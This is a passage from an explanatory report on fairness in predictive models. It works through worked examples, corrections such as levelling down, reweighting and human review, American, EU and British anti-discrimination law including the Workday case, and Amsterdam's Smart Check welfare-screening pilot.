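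In the two-group example, ill people have an average score of 0.602 in group A and 0.454 in group B. Lowering A's average to B's would mean giving 86% of group A the same score, 0.43, whatever their symptoms. The gap between the average scores of healthy people in the two groups would then double, from 0.11 to 0.22. Equalising the averages for healthy people is impossible, because group A's is 0.300 and even a useless score that gave everyone in B the group's base rate would raise B's only to 0.26. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalise scores among defendants who did not reoffend. They concluded that the most useful change would be better data or better inputs for Black defendants.

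### Levelling down

A correction levels down when it closes a gap by making one group worse off without making the other better off. In the illness example, lowering A's false positive rate and raising B's both level down. The first raises the cost of A's errors by 146, the second raises the cost of B's errors by 126, and neither changes anything for the other group.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this is a common result of how the field defines fairness. Most methods measure only the gap between groups and close it in whichever way loses the least accuracy. In the table, that means missing 69 more ill people in group A, which equalises the miss rates without helping any ill person in group B.

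Something similar happened in the kidney study, where Nakamoto and colleagues also tried an off-the-shelf method from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit. It produced a model with 96% accuracy. Among patients whose kidneys failed, the model caught at least as large a share of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as of white patients, but it caught only 14% overall, compared with 38% for the ordinary model. Someone who looked only at accuracy and the gaps between groups would have thought it was the best model in the study.

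Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down needlessly harms people where good performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine. They also think it shows too little concern for the people affected, can stigmatise them, and wastes a chance to reduce real inequality. They add that few theories of justice support it, because under most of them it matters how well off people are, not only how equal they are.

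They propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of a maximum gap between groups. For example, a clinic might require the model to catch at least 85% of ill people in each group. In the table, the rule that raises B's false positive rate to A's almost exactly meets this standard, because it lowers B's miss rate to 15.0%. This change is levelling down if the aim is to equalise false alarms, but it is an improvement for B's ill people if the aim is to find more of them. It adds nine false alarms for each extra ill person it finds, so a clinic that adopted the standard would be treating a miss in group B as at least nine times as bad as a false alarm, rather than three times.

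Making one group worse off isn't always levelling down. If the clinic had only 600 places, a place taken from someone in A would go to someone in B. If the flag led to a fraud investigation instead of treatment, lowering A's false positive rate would spare 146 honest people, and taxpayers would pay for the undetected fraud.

### Sending close cases to people

Another option is to let the model decide the clear cases and have a person review those near the threshold. Researchers have also built models that give no decision in some cases, which Benger and Ligett describe as one way to make flags equally reliable across groups. Human review makes sense when the reviewer can get information the model lacks, for example by examining the patient.

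Reviewers are worth using only if they are fairly accurate. Suppose people review all 700 cases with a score of 0.4 and judge three-quarters of both the ill and the healthy correctly. The cost of errors falls from 770 to 665, before paying for the reviews, and the gap in false positive rates halves to 12 points. If they are right only 60% of the time, the cost rises to 854, so the clinic would do better to flag everyone with that score. Reviewers break even when they are right two-thirds of the time. Research that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite found that COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

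Reviewers may also bring back the gap that the developers removed. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of judges in Virginia, who changed their sentencing when they first received risk scores but later relied on the scores less. The judges also weighed other factors, including defendants' age, gender and race. Stevenson and Doleac concluded that removing bias from a score won't necessarily remove bias from the decisions people make with it. Reviewers can also rely too heavily on a model, as British investigators did with face matches.

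### How far the criteria can be combined

Calibration and equal error rates conflict when both apply to the same output. Reich and Vijaykumar avoid the conflict by requiring the score to be calibrated and the flags to have equal error rates. They proved that a calibrated score with a single threshold *t* can produce a given set of flags if, in every group, the share of positives is at least *t* among flagged people and below *t* among unflagged people.

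The rule in the table that equalises both error rates passes this test at a threshold of 0.25.

| | Flagged | Of whom ill | Not flagged | Of whom ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 566 | 61% | 434 | 19% |
| Group B | 495 | 42% | 505 | 10% |

The developer can use these percentages as scores. People in group A get 0.61 or 0.19, and people in group B get 0.42 or 0.10. The scores are calibrated within both groups, everyone faces the same threshold, and the error rates are equal. The cost is 907, the same as without calibration. Reich and Vijaykumar's full method keeps as much detail in the scores as it can. Applied to COMPAS, it removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues couldn't do this because they required equal average scores, which is a different condition from equal error rates at a threshold.

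The calibration has drawbacks, however. Two people in group A with the same 40% risk may get scores of 0.61 and 0.19 by chance. The scores are right on average, but they hide information that the developer has and that a doctor would want to use. The flags also remain less reliable for group B, where 42% of flagged people are ill, than for group A, where 61% are.

Benger and Ligett start from the other side of the COMPAS dispute. They look for the best flags that mean the same thing in every group, with equal PPVs and equal shares of positives among unflagged people. In the two-group example, a threshold of 0.25 gives a PPV of 57% in A and 50% in B, and 10% of unflagged people are ill in both groups. The lowest-cost way to equalise the PPVs is to flag another 125 people in A who scored 0.1. This lowers A's PPV to 50%, but it raises the cost to 845 and A's false positive rate from 52.6% to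 72.4%.

On real data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 86.8% for American credit scores and from 81.9% to 81.7% for income predictions. But among people the credit model predicted would default, the share who would have repaid rose from 13% to 23% for Black borrowers and from 20% to 23% for white borrowers. With many groups, there may be no rule that makes a flag exactly as likely to be correct in each, so Benger and Ligett suggest minimising the differences instead.

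Accepting a small gap is often the most practical compromise. When scores are fine-grained, closing the first few points of a gap adds the least to the expected cost, because it changes decisions only for people close to the threshold. Leaving someone with a 26% risk unflagged adds only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for someone with a 40% risk. Closing half of a gap can therefore add much less than half the expected cost of closing all of it. A developer can set a maximum gap, or use a penalty that determines how much extra error to accept for a smaller gap. One version of Reich and Vijaykumar's method uses such a penalty, and it also works when exact equality is impossible. Nakamoto and colleagues point out that a maximum suits a regulator who wants a limit, whereas a penalty suits someone who wants to weigh fairness against accuracy.

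### How large the trade-off is in practice

For several years the best-known evidence pointed to a serious conflict between fairness and other goals. Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017) that applying the usual fairness criteria to bail decisions means giving up some public safety. Their reasoning matches the example, in which every departure from the single best threshold raised the cost. But in 2021 Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani studied public-policy projects that chose a limited number of people for help or inspection, and found that they could make the selection much fairer with a negligible loss of accuracy.

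Both findings can be right. If a programme has room for a few hundred people and thousands have similar scores, swapping some people near the cut-off changes little. The loss is larger when the groups' base rates are far apart and the correction has to change decisions for people far from the cut-off.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that the loss from correcting a gap in criminal justice is overstated, because studies measure it against arrests. From 60,789 COMPAS assessments, they estimated that Black people received scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. The variables they list include age, sex and marital status but no count of past arrests, so differences in criminal record may explain part of that difference. They then trained an ordinary model on the COMPAS ratings. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the data, and 2.66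 times as likely in the model's predictions. Some of that increase would happen with any model that turns probabilities into yes-or-no predictions.

Next they used Fairlearn to train models with equal selection rates or equal error rates, and checked the predictions against new arrests within two years. The figures below call a high-risk prediction "positive", the opposite of their paper's convention. The test covered 1,244 people, of whom 441 were arrested again.

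| | Ordinary model 1 | Equal selection rates | Ordinary model 2 | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, not flagged (of 441) | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Not arrested again, flagged (of 803) | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| FPR, Black people | 17.5% | 0.6% | 26.7% | 7.5% |
| FPR, others | 6.1% | 0.2% | 10.1% | 2.7% |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that the fairer models miss more people who are arrested again, but they don't count all of these misses as a loss, because they think the arrest records are biased against Black people. Biased records can make a fairer rule look worse than it is, as they would in the fraud example.

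The argument doesn't justify the model with equal selection rates. That model equalises the rates by flagging almost nobody (23 of the 1,244 people), and it is barely more accurate than a model that flags nobody (64.6%). Bias in arrests of Black people also can't explain the results for everyone else, where the model misses 47 more people who were arrested again and wrongly flags only 26 fewer who were not.

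The model with equal error rates is better evidence for their view, since its accuracy hardly changed. But it still mainly flags fewer people, which prevents 102 false alarms and adds 110 misses. Judged by arrests, that is an improvement only if a miss is at least slightly less bad than a false alarm, and in the published estimates Chouldechova cites, a miss is at least 2.6 times as bad. Among people who were not arrested again, Black people were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as others, up from 2.6 times before. The gap in percentage points shrank because the model flags fewer people in both groups.

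Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe an earlier study of American mortgage applications that Khern-am-nuai wrote with Leying Zou. A fairness constraint reduced the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of others also rose, from 148,611 to 157,679, so the correction didn't level down. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by 15 points for Black applicants, but accuracy meant agreement with lenders' past decisions, which the study found to be biased. The data don't record repayment, so the study can't show how many of the additional loans would have defaulted. Lenders would lose money on the defaults, and the borrowers could lose their homes.

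## What anti-discrimination law requires and forbids

Some of the corrections in the previous section treat people differently because of their group, which anti-discrimination law often forbids. It can also require an organisation to justify a gap it leaves uncorrected. The conflict is sharpest in American employment law, which has rules against both different treatment and unjustified gaps.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

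Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. An employer can break this law through disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of their group. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives the example of a policy that women can't be police officers. Disparate impact means applying one rule to everyone when the rule harms one group more and the employer can't justify it.

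The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers more often than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions didn't make the requirements lawful.

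Congress changed Title VII in 1991 to set out how such cases work. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, describes three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
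3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

With a predictive model, the first step is mostly counting. At the second step, the recorded outcome is again a problem. A hiring model trained on managers' ratings may predict those ratings accurately, but if the managers underrated one group, its accuracy is weak evidence that the score is related to the job. At the third step, model multiplicity could help the complainant, because an equally accurate model may reject fewer people from the disadvantaged group. An employer that has already searched for such a model is in a stronger position.

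### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it was less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. A lower ratio didn't by itself make a practice illegal, because the employer could still justify it.

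In the two-group example, suppose the outcome is leaving the job within a year, and the employer rejects everyone the model flags. Not being flagged is then the favourable result.

| Threshold | Accepted from group A | Accepted from group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 0.78 |

Both ratios are below 0.8, although the score is calibrated in both groups. The four-fifths rule is a looser form of the requirement that selection rates be equal, so a model can fail it just because base rates differ. The rule also doesn't measure errors, so an employer could pass with a model that picks the wrong people from group A, as long as it picks enough of them.

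The ratio depends on which result counts as favourable. At a threshold of 0.5 the employer nearly passes, yet it rejects group A three times as often as group B. If the flag led to something desirable, such as a place on a training course, the same flags would favour 10% of group B and 30% of group A, a ratio of 0.33.

Combining results for different jobs can completely hide a gap between groups. Stanford University research found that a hiring tool can pass an overall audit while systematically screening out some groups (described in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

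| | Group C accepted | Group D accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 480 of 800 (60%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 0.67 |
| Office job | 20 of 200 (10%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.25 |
| Both jobs | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The tool selects applicants from group C at a lower rate than other applicants for both jobs, but most of group C applied for the job that is easier to get. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job, and for each employer if several use the same tool.

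### Why an employer can't simply adjust the results

At a threshold of 0.5, the employer needs to accept only 20 more people from group A to reach a ratio of 0.8. It could accept 20 of the 300 people in A who scored 0.8 and still reject everyone in B with that score. This would be disparate treatment, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 specifically forbids it by barring employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which employment agencies reported each person's score as a percentile within their own racial group.

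The ban rules out separate hiring thresholds for different groups, and probably also separate recalibration for each group. The Supreme Court had already rejected a similar practice in 1978, in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart*. The city's water and power department made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The difference in life expectancy was real, but the Court held that the department had to treat women as individuals. Under this approach, an employer may break the law by using a score that is accurate only because it takes a person's sex into account, even if the score is well calibrated.

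Discarding test results to avoid a disparate-impact claim can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and it feared such a claim. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination, because the city didn't have strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

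The employer could instead loosen the rule for everyone. If it accepted a random 10% of all applicants who scored 0.8, it would take 30 more people from A and 10 more from B, and the ratio would rise to 0.80. Of those 40 people, 32 would leave within a year. This might still be legally risky, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

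That view is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact case, since finding a less discriminatory alternative requires comparing results by group. *Ricci* leaves some room for such comparisons, because the Court said employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. Employers should therefore compare models on old data before scoring real applicants. It is less clear whether a developer may use race in training weights, as the kidney researchers did. The finished model gives the same score to people with the same inputs, but a court could still ask why the developer chose those weights.

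The 1991 ban covers only employment tests. Courts and police forces must also follow the Constitution, and in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a law isn't unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another. A defendant therefore can't win a constitutional case just by showing that COMPAS has unequal false positive rates across races. But a court that set a different threshold for each race would face the strictest form of judicial review. The rules on sex are looser. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores that took gender into account, reasoning that this made them more accurate.

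### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government now opposes much of this part of the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281), according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The order's aim was to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

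The Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026, in its answer to a question from the EEOC's chair. It concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional. Nearly every hiring requirement has a disparate impact on some group, it argued, so employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will start making decisions by race to avoid them. To remove that pressure, the Office reads all three steps narrowly:

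- The employer needs to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related from the start.
- The complainant must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The complainant must also identify an alternative that would work equally well, taking its cost into account.

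Under this reading, an employer with a calibrated score for job performance would almost always win, whatever its four-fifths ratio. It could also argue that different base rates, not the model, caused the gap.

The Office treats disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent, which fits *Griggs* badly, since the courts there had found no intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of it, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Supreme Court said that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation". Congress also put the word "necessity" into the law in 1991, and "convenient" is a strained reading of it. The worry about quotas is more persuasive, because in *Ricci* an employer discarded a test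 over its racial results.

On 29 June the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on them in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). On 31 July a rule removed the Uniform Guidelines from the government's own hiring regulations. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

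In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The change matters for models that use arrests as an input, because the chance that an offence leads to an arrest varies by race, crime and city.

On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The same day it voted to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission had used these figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Without them,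 outsiders will find it harder to notice a gap between groups.

These decisions don't change the statute. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the June opinion left private and state-law claims in place, and Crowell & Moring note that the opinion lacks the force of law. National Law Review also reports that the EEOC said in advance that its rule on the Guidelines wouldn't affect how other agencies use them. Employers now face less risk of a federal investigation but can still lose in court, where a ratio well below four-fifths remains useful evidence even if no agency endorses the cut-off.

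### The states and the Workday case

Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September 2026 with joint guidance. They say neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate-impact rules remain enforceable under federal and state law. They also accept that a business's specific needs may justify unequal effects in hiring. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), accused the administration of falsely describing established protections as illegal. A company that hires in several states therefore can't rely on the federal position alone.

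Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent illegal discrimination, including disparate impact. Users had to assess the system's effects and tell people when it contributed to an unfavourable decision. The law made an exception for testing a system to find and reduce discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to narrow it. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 while they argued over changes, so companies may need to check which version is in force.

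The most important American lawsuit over these tools is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it, and says they all rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, and in 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case.

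On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to remove later additions to the lawsuit, according to a Reuters story published in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's anti-discrimination law doesn't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the law could apply because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. If other courts follow her, one state's law could cover a software company's customers across the country.

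Lin also allowed a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act that the software uses signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 continue.

Workday denies the allegations. It says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, not at "protected traits like race, age, or disability". If that is true, it is a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against one of disparate impact. For example, a model that uses employment gaps can reject people who have been ill more often than others, even if it has no information about health.

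The ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminates. Sellers reports that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools, but that total doesn't show which groups the applicants belonged to. The plaintiffs still need evidence that a particular feature of the software caused a gap between groups, and getting it will probably require access to Workday's data. This may partly explain why there have been so few similar cases. Many applicants also don't know that software screened them.

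### European Union law

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, much as American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that there was none. Other directives set similar rules on sex, and on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation at work.

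If a welfare agency used the fraud version of the two-group example, detecting fraud would be a legitimate aim. A score that predicts fraud would probably be an appropriate means if the records aren't skewed. The agency would have the most trouble showing necessity, because it would have to explain why it couldn't detect as much fraud while burdening group A less, for example with better inputs or a different model. This test is much stricter than the one the Office of Legal Counsel proposes for American employers.

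Direct discrimination is harder to justify, even when it makes predictions more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate statistics. As in *Manhart*, a real difference between group averages didn't justify charging individuals differently. EU law allows some positive action to compensate for existing disadvantages, but the Court has rejected schemes that give one sex automatic priority.

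The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, must examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or specify which measure of bias to use.

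A developer who doesn't know people's ethnicity can't easily compare error rates between ethnic groups, but EU data protection law generally forbids the use of such sensitive data. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems. Developers may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must limit access to the data, not pass it to others, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

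The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in uses such as hiring and credit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and extending the exception for sensitive data to other AI systems. Developers should check the final timetable before relying on either date. The rules on indirect discrimination apply regardless of when these duties begin.

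### Britain's public sector equality duty

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test for indirect discrimination, under which a rule that disadvantages one group must be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The public sector equality duty also requires public bodies to have due regard, when making decisions, to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups.

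The Court of Appeal applied the duty to facial recognition in 2020, in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police, which had scanned crowds for people on a watchlist. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it ruled that the force had breached the duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to check for bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable, but held that it didn't release the police from their duty. It also held that having an officer check each match before anyone acted on it was not enough.

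The police face searches discussed earlier raise the same issue. Under the *Bridges* ruling, forces can't rely on a supplier's assurances or on human checks instead of finding out how error rates differ between groups. But the duty concerns how public bodies reach a decision, so a force that measured the gap, considered it seriously and recorded its reasons could meet the duty and still choose a threshold that leaves the gap in place. It could then face a separate claim of indirect discrimination.

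### Who must justify a gap, and which gap

These laws largely settle who has to give reasons. American employers must do so once a complainant has shown that a practice caused the gap, and organisations in the EU must do so once the facts suggest discrimination. British public bodies must consider the question before anyone complains. None of the laws specifies which error rate should be equal, and phrases such as "particular disadvantage" leave open which measure a judge should use. That choice can determine whether there is a gap at all. In the fraud version of the example, at a threshold of 0.5, a lawyer who compared selection rates, as the four-fifths rule did, would find that the agency investigates group A three times as often as group B. An honest claimant in group A would point to the false positive rates, and the agency would probably point to the PPV, which is the same for both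 groups. The agency will have a better case if it chose its measure before seeing the results and can explain the choice by the harm each error does to the people it investigates.

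## Testing in use: a welfare-screening model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam carried out most of the steps described so far on a single model. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check to screen welfare applications and pick out those that investigators should examine. The city had good reason to be careful, because Dutch officials had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

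Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that requested the city's code and documents in 2023 and got them immediately. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through the people involved.

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first reading and send fewer people to investigators, with a larger share of them having problems in their applications. A positive here is an application that deserved investigation, whether for fraud or an honest mistake.

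### What the city built

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual inputs. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them positive, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. If 7% of applications were positive and the training mix was even, the odds correction would turn a score of 0.56 into a real risk of about 9%. By the cost formula, flagging at 9% means treating one missed case as about as bad as ten needless investigations, although the city wanted to spare people such investigations. The correction is rough because caseworkers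 had chosen the training cases for looking suspicious. But the true share of positives may be lower than 7%, since an advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

The recorded outcome was also doubtful. The city admitted that its staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" differently, and if caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could have learned that pattern.

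### One model, four verdicts

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating (FPR) | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |
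| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged (100% − PPV) | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |

By three of these measures the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. By the third measure in the table it was biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Among all applicants, non-Dutch people were 29% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, but among applicants with nothing to investigate, they were 70% more likely to be flagged.

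The city chose the last measure, often called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought that the share of flags that are wrong measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. The city's choice is reasonable when a flag is a burden, but the measure divides by the whole group, including people who did need investigating. Dividing the false positive share by the FPR shows that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were positive, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, the FPR for non-Dutch applicants would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch ones.

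This objection matters less in real use. If only 5% of applications are positive, nearly all applications in each group need no investigation, and a false positive share of 13.7% corresponds to an FPR of 14.4%. The two measures differ so much in the table mainly because the test data had so many positives.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The first model more often wrongly flagged men and people without Dutch nationality, while the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

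### What reweighting repaired and what it worsened

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. For people with a non-Western nationality, positive cases counted for less and negative cases for more. For people with a Western nationality, the city did the opposite.

The two-group example shows how a common version of this method works, with group A standing in for the non-Western applicants. The developer calculates how many positives and negatives each group would have if both had the overall base rate of 34.5%, then divides those numbers by the actual ones.

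| | Actual number | Number at the overall base rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 430 | 345 | 0.80 |
| Group A, negative | 570 | 655 | 1.15 |
| Group B, positive | 260 | 345 | 1.33 |
| Group B, negative | 740 | 655 | 0.89 |

The developer then retrains the model on the weighted cases, in which group membership no longer predicts the outcome. If the inputs fully revealed a person's group, someone with a real risk of 40% would now score 0.32 if they were in group A and 0.50 if they were in group B. Smart Check didn't use nationality, so reweighting could affect its scores only through inputs related to nationality.

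Reweighting worked by the city's chosen measure, the false positive share. Before it, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and afterwards the two groups' shares were almost equal. In internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. This can happen because reweighting raises the scores of lower-risk people in one group and lowers those of higher-risk people in the other.

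Full-time parents also fared worse after reweighting. The first model already wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and the gap widened, probably because the reweighted model gave more weight to inputs related to having children. A spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model can't be equal across them on every measure, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes slightly too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The theorem behind this limit also doesn't explain the result for parents, because it concerns conflicts between different measures for the same groups.

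Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that closing the gap for migrants as a whole wouldn't protect migrant women, or migrant women in certain areas. The advisory council persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment, which it called disproportionate because so few applications were fraudulent.

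### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on real applicants. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August. When the model flagged an applicant, one person checked whether the case was worth investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

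The model assessed nearly 1,600 applications. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and flagged applications were hardly more likely to have real problems than those caseworkers picked. The bias also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months of testing. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It now lists the model as "out of use" in its register,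 but still claims there that the model treats groups more equally than staff do.

### What went wrong and what remains unexplained

The training mix explains the excess of flags fairly well. A threshold of 0.56 makes sense when half the cases are positive but is much too low when very few are. Test data with a mix similar to the training data can't reveal this. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved the problem by raising the threshold. By the odds correction, a real risk of 56% would correspond to a score of about 0.94 if 7% of applications were positive.

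The reversal is harder to explain, because the city calculated everyone's scores the same way. It could partly be chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a rate 22% higher for women, and half of the 1,600 applicants were women. The gap would be 3.3 percentage points, give or take 3.6, so a model that treated men and women equally could have produced it.

The applicants may also have changed, because the earlier test used applications from the pandemic. If the city adjusted the weights until the gap closed on the data it had, part of the improvement may have been luck that didn't carry over to new applicants.

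The staff who checked the flags are another possible cause. An application counts as wrongly flagged only if these staff decide it didn't need investigating. If they cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, those groups would have more false positives whatever the model did. The pilot's pattern matches the one the city had found among its caseworkers. This explanation is only a guess, but the city could have tested it by having a second person assess a sample of cases without knowing the first verdict.

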